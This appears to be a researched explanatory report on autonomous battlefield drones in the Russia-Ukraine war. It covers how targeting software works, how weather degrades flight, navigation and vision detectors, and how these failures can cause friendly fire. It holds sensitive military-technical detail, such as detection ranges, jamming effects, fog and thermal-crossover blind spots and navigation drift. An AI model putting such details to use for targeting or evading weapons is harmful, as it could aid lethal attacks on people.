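# Weather, learned behaviour and friendly fire in autonomous battlefield drones

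## How does an autonomous attack drone decide where to fly and what to hit?

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon to a target. Many of the small ones in the war between Russia and Ukraine fly into the target and explode. A pilot usually steers such a drone by watching video from its camera, which is why it is called a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

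Both armies have also spent about two years moving parts of the pilot's job into software on board the aircraft. How much the software does varies widely, and the word "autonomous" obscures this. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine has no legal definition of the word and that Ukrainian sources often apply it to any uncrewed craft with basic navigation or targeting software. The study is based on dozens of interviews and follows events to about the end of 2024.

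### Who picks the target

Under remote control, a pilot finds the target on the video and flies the drone into it. Under last-mile autonomy, a person still picks the target, and software steers the final part of the attack, even if the radio link fails. Under autonomous target selection, a person sends the drone to an area and software picks something there to strike. Only this last kind of drone is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

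The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, gives the US version of this definition. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". The system still counts as autonomous if an operator watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Last-mile autonomy counts as semi-autonomous because the Department lets software in such systems track a target, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator chooses the target.

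Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. So a drone ordered to hit any T-72 it finds in a ten-kilometre square is an autonomous weapon, however simple its software. The boundary is less clear for homing munitions that lock on after launch. The Department counts these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the operator's chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. That classification depends on a prediction of where the weapon will be and what else will be there, either of which may be wrong.

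The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, puts more weight on what the user knows. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after launch, triggers a strike when its sensor readings fit a "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes a target profile as a generalised approximation of a type of target.

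Neither definition depends on machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the US categories are based on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. Neither definition has the force of a treaty either. States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow more than a decade of talks, and agreed to keep working for another two years, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

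### One mission, step by step

ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on kit, is an example of how the parts fit together. CSIS describes it as a module about the size of a bar of soap, with a camera, a small computer and a pretrained model that recognises targets. The kit works with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot whose rules programmers wrote by hand. The recognition model is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data.

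People make most of the decisions before launch. CSIS reports that a typical FPV strike takes three to six people: a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. If the drone will fly without a radio link, they must also decide before launch which zone it will search, which kinds of object it may attack and when it should give up, because nobody can send it new instructions later.

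In flight, the autopilot continuously estimates the drone's position, speed and heading. It uses motion sensors to predict where the aircraft should be, then corrects the prediction with outside measurements, normally from satellite navigation such as GPS. Without a usable satellite signal, the drone can switch to optical navigation, in which software compares the camera's view of the ground with stored images or measures how the ground moves across the view. ZIR's developers tested this on a three-mile flight that returned to its starting point without GPS. The arithmetic of the estimate is hand-written, while the image matching can be hand-written or learned.

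The search itself is simple. People draw the zone, and the autopilot flies a list of waypoints across it while the camera runs.

Detection and classification are learned, usually by a convolutional neural network, a program full of adjustable numbers that developers tune on labelled pictures until its outputs match the labels. A typical detector draws boxes around possible objects in each video frame and gives each box a label and a score between 0 and 1. A hand-written rule then discards every box that scores below a threshold chosen by a person. CSIS reported that the recognition range on Ukrainian drones had grown from 300 metres to about 1 km on average in combat, or 2 km in the best conditions.

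ZIR's labels include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. None of these labels shows which side an object belongs to, and the two armies use many of the same vehicles, including some captured from each other.

Next, a target must be chosen, usually by an operator who looks at the video and designates one object. If software makes the choice, the simplest method is a hand-written rule that selects the highest-scoring object of a permitted class. A more complex program could rank candidates by threat, by the mission's aims and by how close they are to friendly troops. CSIS lists such ranking among the strengths of AI, but found that systems at the front did not yet go beyond basic recognition and tracking.

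The drone then plots a route to the target and corrects it throughout the approach. A tracker follows the chosen patch of the image from frame to frame ("pixel lock"), and guidance code converts the patch's movement across the image into steering commands. For ZIR, CSIS gives a lock-on distance of 1 km, a precision of roughly 90 cm, and a maximum target speed of 64 km/h.

The last decision is whether to attack or abort. A pilot with a working link can abort at any point. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the US directive requires it to stop or request further input from the operator. A drone without a link cannot request input, and it will stop only if its programmers wrote a test that detects the situation.

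In a drone of this design, learned software only turns images into labelled boxes, but target choice, steering and any abort test all treat those boxes as accurate.

### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

Jamming blocks a radio link with noise. The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Russia turned first to large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and later to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Ukraine has focused most on onboard software. If a drone needs no link, the enemy has no signal to jam or trace to the operator.

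CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. If each attempt is independent, the expected number of drones per hit is one divided by the success rate, so it falls from between five and ten to fewer than two. That fits CSIS's other figure, that units need one or two drones per target where they used to need eight or nine. But CSIS also says success becomes "three to four times" likelier, which holds only if the starting rate was near 20 percent. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that sells a target-lock module from $150, claims an improvement of two to five times. It is plausible that autonomy raises the success rate, but the size of the gain is uncertain because none of these numbers comes from a controlled comparison and manufacturers have an interest in them.

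Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and CSIS reports that operators take between 30 minutes and a day to learn to use a drone with autonomous features.

Last-mile autonomy solves only part of the jamming problem, because the operator still needs a link good enough to see and designate the target. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link before then, either the mission fails or the software has to pick the target. This creates pressure to move from the routine arrangement, in which a person picks the target, to the contested one, in which software does. If a drone receives nothing after launch, operators also cannot warn it that friendly troops have moved into its search zone.

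### Distribution shift and friendly fire

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a system and the data the system encounters in use. It matters because developers usually split one dataset at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other, as Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The resulting score measures accuracy in conditions like those in the dataset.

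In a hypothetical example, a detector errs on 2 percent of clear images and 30 percent of foggy ones. If 5 percent of the test images are foggy, the test gives an error rate of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30, or 3.4 percent. In a week when 60 percent of the images are foggy, the same detector errs 18.8 percent of the time. The rate rises because more of the images are foggy, although the detector is as accurate as before on each kind of image. Besides weather, Colijn and Podar mention environments that change as a war goes on, and new uniforms, which alter what a given appearance means.

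Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an unintended attack on one's own or allied forces. The directive's wider term, unintended engagement, covers any use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, including civilians. Both terms refer to what humans intended, so a drone can work exactly as its developers trained it and still commit fratricide. Two familiar types of friendly fire correspond to steps of the mission: errors of position, where fire meant for the enemy lands on friendly troops, and errors of identification, where someone mistakes friendly troops for the enemy.

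### Three things that "learned behaviour shifts" can mean

Someone who says a drone's learned behaviour shifted with the weather may mean any of three events, each of which requires different evidence.

A fixed model can mislabel an object when snow or haze makes the image unlike those it was trained on. The drone has not learned anything new, because the network's numbers have not changed. The same image would still produce the same boxes and labels, so an investigator with the recorded video and the software could reproduce the mistake.

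A drone's behaviour can also change because a fixed planner makes a new decision. A planner is a program that compares possible actions and chooses the action *a* with the highest value *U*(*a*, *s*), where *s* is the current estimate of the situation, including position, remaining battery and detected objects. For example, if a headwind drains the battery, the estimated range shrinks, and the planner may replace a distant target with a nearer one. This use of the same rule on an updated estimate is called re-planning, and it is often what the designers wanted. It goes wrong if *s* is false, or if *U* leaves out something important, such as the position of friendly troops. Unfamiliar input can make *s* false, so one flight may involve both unfamiliar input and re-planning.

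The remaining possibility is that developers changed the model itself by retraining it or installing an update. This is common in Ukraine, where companies favour small models that they can retrain quickly. The team behind Zvook, a network of acoustic sensors that identifies aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to collect data on a new type and then updates every sensor remotely, CSIS reports. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed US jet, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in flight, according to Hindustan Times, but both programs were already finished. Colijn and Podar warn of weapons that adjust their own parameters during use, but they give no fielded example, and the drone scenarios in their paper are invented. The version history is the evidence to look for when a model has changed, since tests of the old version may not hold for the new one.

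### What is in use in late 2026

Hindustan Times reports that last-mile autonomy is routine on both sides, and CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but this doesn't show what share of all strikes they make up. That share began very low. In 2024 Ukrainian forces started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while the country built nearly 2 million drones that year. In tests that September, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology.

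Evidence for autonomous target selection is much thinner and comes mainly from reports on Russian drones, especially the one that struck an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. CSIS's 2026 paper says that no one is fielding "true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia's V2U drone the closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These claims are not quite consistent, probably because they apply different standards. For CSIS, end-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives a goal and works out the route, navigation, target and manner of attack. Under Directive 3000.09, the only test is whether the weapon selects and engages targets, and a narrow classifier on a consumer computer board can be enough for that.

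Other capabilities are still being tested or planned. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to a YFQ-44A in flight, and the drone's onboard software carried them out. Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones under one soldier's control in January, but nobody has independently verified the claim. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, although US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, acknowledges that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

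Outsiders can seldom check such statements for a particular strike. A drone with last-mile autonomy can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that picks its own target. The two differ in their software and in what a person did before impact, and an investigator may have only the wreckage to work from. Public information often leaves the human role in an attack unclear, according to A News.

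## What does bad weather do to the aircraft, its sensors and its sense of position?

The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test flight in which light rain sent a self-navigating drone off course. On a training field in western Ukraine, a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, first photographed the route to a practice target, a civilian car, and the car itself from every angle. The pictures went to a D4, a cheap one-way attack drone, whose software had to find the car by comparing them with the view from its own camera. Soon after launch, rain blurred that camera and the D4 strayed for about 20 minutes. The operators didn't touch the controls, and the drone eventually corrected itself and made a few swoops over the car.

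The flight shows that even light rain can cause this failure and that a drone can recover from it without help, but a single flight can't establish how often either happens. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one recovery in one attempt rules out only recovery rates below 5 percent. The account includes neither a flight log nor the distance off course, and it is unclear whether the rain had stopped by the time the drone recovered.

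Weather may also have ended a combat flight near Pokrovsk, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The crew of an HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, had chosen the day based on the forecast for wind, rain and cloud. The sky clouded over anyway, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted. On its next deployment the crew hit a truck and credited the better weather. But on the aborted flight the HX-2 also had trouble connecting to its ground station at launch, and its commander said it is vulnerable to electronic warfare, so cloud is only one possible cause.

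Both aircraft could still fly. Worse weather can take away that ability too.

### Wind, cold and ice

A drone flies relative to the air, so wind changes its speed over the ground. A drone with an airspeed of 20 m/s covers 10 km in 500 seconds in still air. Against a 10 m/s headwind it takes 1,000 seconds, and the motors draw power the whole time.

Ten metres per second is also the typical manufacturer's wind limit for ordinary small drones. In *Weather constraints on global drone flyability*, Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues (2021) took the median limits of the fifty models most often registered for commercial use in the United States: wind up to 10 m/s, temperatures from 0 to 40 °C, and no rain. The manufacturer of a weather-resistant delivery drone allowed wind up to 14 m/s, temperatures from −20 to 46 °C, and up to 50 mm of rain an hour. They compared these limits with ten years of hourly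 weather data. At the median location on Earth, the ordinary drones could fly for 5.7 hours a day and the weather-resistant one for 20.4. In winter at 60° north, somewhat north of Ukraine, the ordinary drones could fly only about 10 percent of the time.

These figures are based on manufacturers' limits, which armies can exceed. They also cover only wind, temperature and precipitation, so an hour of thick fog can count as flyable.

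A civilian operator can respond to bad weather by landing. *Implementation of drone based delivery of medical supplies in North-East India* describes a medical-delivery trial in which high wind and drizzle forced a drone to make an emergency landing partway along its route. An armed drone without a radio link would need a prewritten rule for such landings and somewhere safe to land.

Cold shortens flights because it slows the chemistry inside a battery. In *Study on low-temperature cycle failure mechanism of a ternary lithium ion battery*, cells that delivered 24.5 ampere-hours at 25 °C delivered 10.5 on their first discharge at −10 °C, a loss of 57 percent. Typical multirotor drones fly for 20 to 40 minutes, according to *A System-Level Review of Bio-Inspired Technologies for Next-Generation UAVs*. The same loss would cut a 30-minute flight to about 13 minutes. The loss in a real drone is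 probably smaller, since a battery warms as it discharges and crews can heat it before launch. But the front can also be much colder than the test, and UNITED24 Media reported temperatures of −20 °C there in February 2026.

Freezing weather can break the link even to fibre-optic drones, which cannot be jammed. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s jam-proof drones have one weakness* (2026), the modules that send and receive signals over the cable are typically rated for 0 to 70 °C. Below 0 °C, condensation and frequency drift can weaken or cut the signal.

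Ice acts much faster. In *UAV Icing*, Müller, Villeneuve and Hann (2026) ran a 0.53-metre propeller in a refrigerated wind tunnel and sprayed it with water droplets. After 60 seconds, droplets of 20 micrometres had reduced thrust by about a quarter, and droplets of 40 micrometres had eliminated it. At 60 micrometres the loss was 120 percent, so the propeller was producing drag.

The damage was worst at −5 °C and mildest at −15 °C, the coldest temperature tested. Just below 0 °C, water spreads over the blade before it freezes and can form rough, horn-like shapes. In colder air, more of it freezes where it lands.

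The percentages overstate what a drone would lose in flight, because the researchers held the motor at 4,200 revolutions per minute and an autopilot would normally speed it up. At 4,400, the propeller still had a fifth of its thrust after a minute. But speeding up the motor uses more energy, and the iced propeller already needed up to 60 percent more power in the main tests.

Ice also corrupts measurements. Ubiq Aerospace, an ice-protection company that includes two of the three researchers, warns that ice can block an airspeed sensor within seconds. The false reading may then cause the autopilot to stall the aircraft or put it into a dive.

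### What cameras and infrared sensors lose

A raindrop on a lens bends light out of focus and hides part of the image. The hidden patch stays in the same place in every frame while the ground moves past, so tracking software can mistake its edge for a fixed landmark.

Snow interferes with a drone's camera even after it has stopped falling, because fresh snow reflects 80 to 90 percent of sunlight. If the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, a dark vehicle becomes a silhouette with little internal detail. If it exposes for the vehicle, the snow turns plain white and loses the texture that navigation software needs.

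When cloud is low, a drone must fly either above it, where the camera cannot record the ground, or below it, where the camera covers a narrower strip. A downward camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 580 metres wide from a height of 500 metres, but only about 115 metres from 100 metres. The narrower strip contains fewer landmarks, and they cross the image five times as fast.

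Fog differs from a wet lens because its effect grows with distance. Droplets scatter some of the target's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it, until target and background fade to the same grey. For an object seen horizontally through even fog in daylight, the standard formula is

contrast = initial contrast × exp(−βd)

where *d* is the distance and β, the extinction coefficient, measures how strongly the air removes light from the beam. Visibility, *V*, is the distance at which 2 percent of the contrast remains. Setting exp(−βV) equal to 0.02 gives V = 3.912/β, because 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50.

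With 10 km visibility, β is 0.391 per kilometre, and about 82 percent of the contrast remains at 500 metres (exp(−0.196)). With 1 km visibility, β is ten times as large, and only about 14 percent remains at the same distance.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 100 m | At 500 m | At 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 96% | 82% | 68% |
| 1 km | 68% | 14% | 2% |
| 200 m | 14% | under 0.01% | effectively none |

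The last column matters because CSIS gave 1 km as the average range at which Ukrainian drones recognise targets in combat. Suppose a detector needs half the original contrast. It could then work at up to 1.8 km when visibility is 10 km, if the target still covered enough pixels, but only up to about 180 metres when visibility is 1 km. At that range, a drone closing at 20 m/s would have about nine seconds to detect, classify and either attack or abort. The detector may also mislabel an object well before its contrast disappears.

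The formula is only a guide, partly because a camera looking steeply down through a shallow layer of fog looks through less of it than the formula assumes. Software can increase the remaining contrast, but it also amplifies the camera's noise. Some weather services define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent, which changes the constant to about 3.0 and leaves 22 percent of the contrast at 500 metres when visibility is 1 km.

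A coordinator of Ukrainian air-defence crews told the Kyiv Independent that a scope that normally reaches about 2,000 metres reaches 100 to 200 metres in rain and snow (*Ukraine's autumn rains are dampening Kyiv's air defense*). A military mapper quoted in *Russian troops love fog* (Axe, 2026) said Ukrainian drone sorties fell by half when fog covered part of the front on 13 November 2026. Russian forces used the fog to send tanks forward.

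Weather affects a drone much less if it flies to fixed coordinates. In UA.News' *Fog Complicates Air Defense Operations, but Also Hinders Russian Drones*, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said fog hinders operators who steer by camera, but Russia can still launch drones at a set of coordinates. Adding onboard vision therefore makes a drone more dependent on the weather, even as it reduces the need for a radio link.

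Thermal (infrared) cameras are a partial remedy. Most FPV drones carry simple daylight cameras, while thermal ones cost more and are rarer, according to Axe's *The winter fog has arrived. Expect Russian tanks* (2026). Axe reports that on 13 November a Ukrainian regiment hit ten vehicles in the fog using winged drones with thermal cameras. Yet an aviation expert told Kyiv Independent that low cloud, rain, snow and fog interfere with thermal cameras too. Both accounts can be right, because small thermal cameras typically use wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, which pass fairly well through haze and thin fog but are scattered and absorbed by the larger droplets in dense fog and rain.

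Thermal cameras can also lose a target in clear air. They record differences in emitted heat, and a surface emits heat roughly in proportion to ε*T*⁴, where *T* is its absolute temperature and ε is its emissivity, a measure of how efficiently it radiates. If the target and background emit equally, the target disappears from the image. When their emissivities are similar, this happens at equal temperatures, a condition called thermal crossover.

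Crossover usually happens twice a day, because thin metal warms and cools faster than soil. Suppose a parked truck is at 2 °C at dawn and the soil around it is at 6 °C. By late morning the truck is at 24 °C and the soil is at 14 °C. The truck starts darker than the ground in the image and ends brighter, so at some point in between it matches the ground. The reverse happens towards evening. Under overcast skies or in steady rain, temperatures vary less, and the truck and soil can stay close in temperature for hours. People and running engines usually remain warmer than their surroundings, so crossover mostly hides parked vehicles and cold equipment.

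### Losing position without satellites

Weather affects the two methods of optical navigation differently.

Visual odometry measures a drone's movement by tracking distinctive points on the ground from one camera frame to the next. For a camera pointing straight down, ground speed is *hr*/*f*, where *h* is height above the ground, *r* is the speed of the points across the image in pixels per second, and *f* is the focal length in pixels. At a height of 100 metres, with *f* = 1,000 and *r* = 200, the drone is moving at 20 m/s. Most systems add motion sensors, and the method is then called visual-inertial odometry. Each new position is calculated from the one before, so small errors accumulate.

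Fog hides the visual features that a drone's camera tracks to estimate its position. In *Tightly-Coupled Radar-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2026), researchers flew a drone through a building filled with dense fog. The camera occasionally picked up features, but too few to be useful, and the visual-inertial estimate quickly diverged. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) describes a similar trial, where researchers had to carry the drone by hand because its propellers blew the artificial fog away. Both teams used radar, which can measure motion through fog.

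*A2DO* (2025) measured position errors in fog and rain, although for simulated cars rather than aircraft. In one test without other traffic, a visual-inertial method had a position error of 3.2 metres at clear noon, 23.5 metres in fog and 18 metres on a rainy night. A second method had an error of 4 metres at clear noon and failed completely in the other two conditions.

If the camera provides no useful data, the autopilot can fall back on dead reckoning, which calculates position from airspeed, heading and the last estimate of the wind. If the wind then strengthens by 1 m/s and nothing corrects the estimate, after five minutes the drone will be 1 m/s × 300 s = 300 metres from where the autopilot places it. After 20 minutes, the length of time the D4 was off course, the error would be 1.2 km.

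Other errors add to this. At 20 m/s, a compass error of 2 degrees puts the drone about 210 metres to one side of its course after five minutes. Motion sensors can't reliably correct the drift, because a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 300², or 450 metres, over the same time. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), an expert warns that an error on a 200 km autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

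Matching the camera's view to stored images can remove accumulated drift, because each match gives a position on the map. The D4 may have recovered this way, since it carried pictures of its route. Russia's V2U can also navigate with images loaded before flight, according to Calibre Defence.

The stored image must still resemble the ground. Snow covers field boundaries and roads, floodwater moves shorelines, and cloud hides the ground altogether. *GNSS-denied geolocalization of UAVs by visual matching of onboard camera images* (2021) describes changes of season, time of day and weather as a great limitation on the method. Kinnari, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs*, trained a neural network to match images across summer and winter. The network clearly outperformed six other methods and located a real drone, so training can reduce the seasonal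 problem.

Tests disagree on how much weather matters. *ReLATE* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested software that matches a drone's picture to a satellite image of the same place. The software had trained only on clean pictures, and the test applied 27 kinds of artificial degradation to the drone pictures. One existing method ranked the right image first 95 percent of the time with clean pictures, 87 percent in fog, 77 percent with over-exposure (a rough stand-in for glare) and 52 percent in rain. At the worst severity, it averaged 45 percent over all 27 kinds. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to unreliable parts of the picture, scored 61 percent in rain and averaged 50 percent at the worst severity.

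In *PiLoT v2* (2026), by contrast, fog made almost no difference to one method, which placed the camera within 5 metres 96.8 percent of the time in sunshine and 96.4 percent in fog. The two studies tested different tasks, which probably explains part of the gap. The method in *PiLoT v2* refines an approximate starting position, while the software in *ReLATE* searches a whole collection of images without one. Refining a position is easier, and a drone with a recent, accurate position can do that, but after 20 minutes of drift its task is closer to searching without a starting point.

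Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian developer, told Ukrainska Pravda that its OSCAR visual navigation module is accurate to 20 metres by day, at night and in fog (*Ukrainian company Twist Robotics develops visual navigation system for drones*, 2026). The maker of Osiris, another module, reports an average error of under 20 metres, according to UNITED24 Media. A low average can still include rare large errors, especially if most of the flights took place in good weather. Fakti.bg's *Flash* notes that published information does not show how accurate the image-matching system on Russia's newer Geran strike drones is in cloud, in poor visibility or over changed terrain.

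A wrong match can be worse than none, because it moves the estimated position to the wrong place. To prevent this, navigation software commonly accepts a match only if it lies within, say, three standard deviations of the predicted position. If the standard deviation is 20 metres, the software rejects anything more than 60 metres away. After five minutes without a usable image, a realistic standard deviation might be 300 metres, so the limit becomes 900 metres, and several similar fields or road junctions may lie inside it. If the programmers keep the limit at 60 metres instead, the software may reject the correct match and leave the drone's position error uncorrected.

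## Why does a trained vision system misjudge targets when the weather changes?

A drone with an accurate position fix can still attack the wrong vehicle in bad weather. Its detector learned to recognise vehicles from a fixed set of images, which may include few or none taken in such conditions.

### Why unfamiliar pictures cause errors

Let *x* be a picture and *y* its correct label, such as "tank" or "truck". p(*x*) is how often each kind of picture occurs, and p(*y*|*x*) is the probability of each label given the picture. Covariate shift means that p(*x*) changes while p(*y*|*x*) stays the same. After a light snowfall, for example, pictures of snowy tanks become common, but their correct label is still "tank". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images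 and then has to work at night. Its list of causes includes rain or fog heavier than the designers expected.

A detector that had learned p(*y*|*x*) perfectly would still give the best possible answers after such a shift. Real detectors learn an approximation, which is usually most accurate for the kinds of picture that were common in training, because training reduces the average error and rare kinds of picture contribute little to that average. If snowy tanks make up 0.1 percent of the training pictures, a detector can get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

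Scores on clear pictures don't reveal such weaknesses. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested software that searches drone pictures for missing people. On one set of clear pictures, two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, found about 75 percent and 79 percent of the people, respectively. When the researchers digitally cut the light to a third, RT-DETR found nobody. Faster R-CNN still found 45 percent, so the darker pictures must have contained usable information.

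### What dense fog removes

Dense fog can remove that information. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HazyDet*, a collection of hazy drone pictures, added artificial haze with the standard formula

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−β*d*)

Here *J* is an object's brightness in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the haze, and *I* is the brightness the camera records. *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, which is also the share of its contrast that remains.

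Suppose the side of a tank and the side of a truck differ by 40 steps on a camera's brightness scale of 0 to 255. The haze term is the same for both, so in fog the difference is 40*t*. When visibility is 1 km, the difference shrinks to less than six steps at 500 metres and less than one step at 1 km, where the camera's noise would normally hide it.

At that point the change is no longer a pure covariate shift, because p(*y*|*x*) has changed too. In clear air, a uniformly grey picture means no vehicle is in view, but in dense fog the same picture may have a tank in it. If nine out of ten vehicles in the area are trucks, the best possible answer for any vehicle hidden in the grey is "90 percent truck", and further training cannot improve on it. The drone can do better only by getting more information, for example by flying closer or combining several frames.

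### Missed targets

The most common failure in *AegisBench* was that detections disappeared, so an operator would see no box whether nobody was there or the detector had missed someone. When a detector still found a person in a degraded picture, its box usually stayed in the right place.

An attack drone that fails to detect a tank wastes a flight, but failing to detect a person can be much worse. If the software is allowed to attack whenever it detects no civilians or friendly troops near the target, every person it misses makes an attack more likely.

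Some conditions also add false detections. Faster R-CNN's false alarms on 862 pictures rose from 33 to 655 under heavy artificial glare, and the share of its detections that were correct fell from 97 to 51 percent.

### Confident mistakes

Many detectors compute a number *z* for each possible object and convert it to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If *z* is 4, the score is 0.98. The formula doesn't measure how closely the picture resembles the training pictures, so an unfamiliar shape that produces a large *z* gets a high score. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their scores alone can't be used to detect failures.

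Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 boxes scored at 0.8 are correct. Calibration can fail when conditions change even if the scores fall, because accuracy may fall further. With a threshold of 0.8, one in ten accepted boxes might be wrong in clear weather and four in ten in fog, and the scores would not show the difference.

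Scores can be misleading even in good weather, as the thresholds in *AegisBench* illustrate. The researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on clear pictures. F1 is a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct boxes / (all boxes + people present)

Accepting one more box, with probability *p* of being correct, adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if *p* is greater than F1/2. Since F1 can't exceed 1, a well-calibrated detector's best threshold should be 0.5 or lower. Faster R-CNN's best thresholds were 0.99 and 0.96 on the two sets of pictures, so boxes that scored slightly lower were probably wrong more often than right, even in clear weather.

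### Accidental cues and the tank story

Training strengthens any feature that predicts the label in the training pictures, whether or not it belongs to the object. *When data is messy* (Willison, 2020) describes a network that had learned to recognise tench, a kind of fish. The pixels that mattered most to its answer showed human fingers on a green background, because most of the tench photos it was trained on showed anglers holding up their catch. A vehicle detector could similarly come to depend on dust clouds or tracks in mud. It would score well until rain settled the dust or snow covered the tracks.

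The best-known example of an accidental cue is a story about tanks and the weather. In the version that the blogger jefftk quotes in *Detecting Tanks*, researchers train a neural network to recognise tanks partly hidden among trees. The network then fails completely on new pictures of the same woods. Eventually someone notices that the photographer took the pictures with tanks on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to recognise shadows instead of tanks.

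This story is poorly documented. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, collected versions of it going back to 1992, found that they contradict each other, and concluded that it is an urban legend. In one version, the difference comes from how two rolls of film were developed. Gwern thinks the story probably began in the 1960s, when Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, asked a question at a conference on artificial intelligence. About fifty years later, Fredkin recalled hearing a talk on detecting tanks and suggesting that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. That was a guess, and nobody has produced a test that confirmed it. The tench example is better evidence that networks can learn accidental cues.

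### What recent experiments found

*AegisBench* used two sets of real drone pictures: SARD, which shows staged rescue scenes from low altitude, and HERIDAL, which shows wilderness from higher up. It applied nine kinds of artificial degradation at three strengths and kept each detector's threshold fixed, as it would be in flight. The table gives the share of people that one detector, YOLOv11, found under the strongest degradation.

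| Artificial condition | SARD | HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (original pictures) | 89% | 77% |
| Rain | 86% | 6% |
| Smoke | 39% | 41% |
| Dust | 6% | 10% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Rain seems harmless on SARD and disastrous on HERIDAL, probably because of how the researchers drew it. They scaled the length of the streaks to the size of the whole picture. HERIDAL pictures are much larger, but people cover a similar number of pixels in both sets, so the streaks on HERIDAL were several times longer relative to a person. A score for "rain" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the size of the target in the picture.

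Smoke and dust reduced contrast by almost the same amount, but dust impaired detection far more. Contrast alone is therefore a poor predictor of when a detector will fail.

In the low-light test, the pictures had about 1/22 of their original light, which the researchers compare to a dim dusk. All three detectors tested, including Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, found nobody on either set. YOLOv11 did almost as badly on 300 real night pictures from another collection, finding 2 of 759 people. But those pictures show lit city streets, and the researchers had no matching daytime pictures, so unfamiliar scenes may explain part of the failure. *AegisBench* is a preprint by two authors at a high school, but they have published their code and all their results, so others can check them.

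Fog can make detection fail quite suddenly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a YOLOv5m detector, trained only on clear pictures, on videos of drones filmed from the ground with ten levels of artificial fog added. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score that combines how many objects it finds with how many of its boxes are correct, fell by 96 percent between clear air and the thickest fog. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. In one example frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest fog levels and missed it at the other eight.

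The camera pointed up at the sky, so these numbers don't transfer directly to a drone that looks down at vehicles. The researchers also had no distance measurements and made the fog thickest in the centre of each picture, where most of the drones were, so their fog levels don't correspond to any particular visibility in metres.

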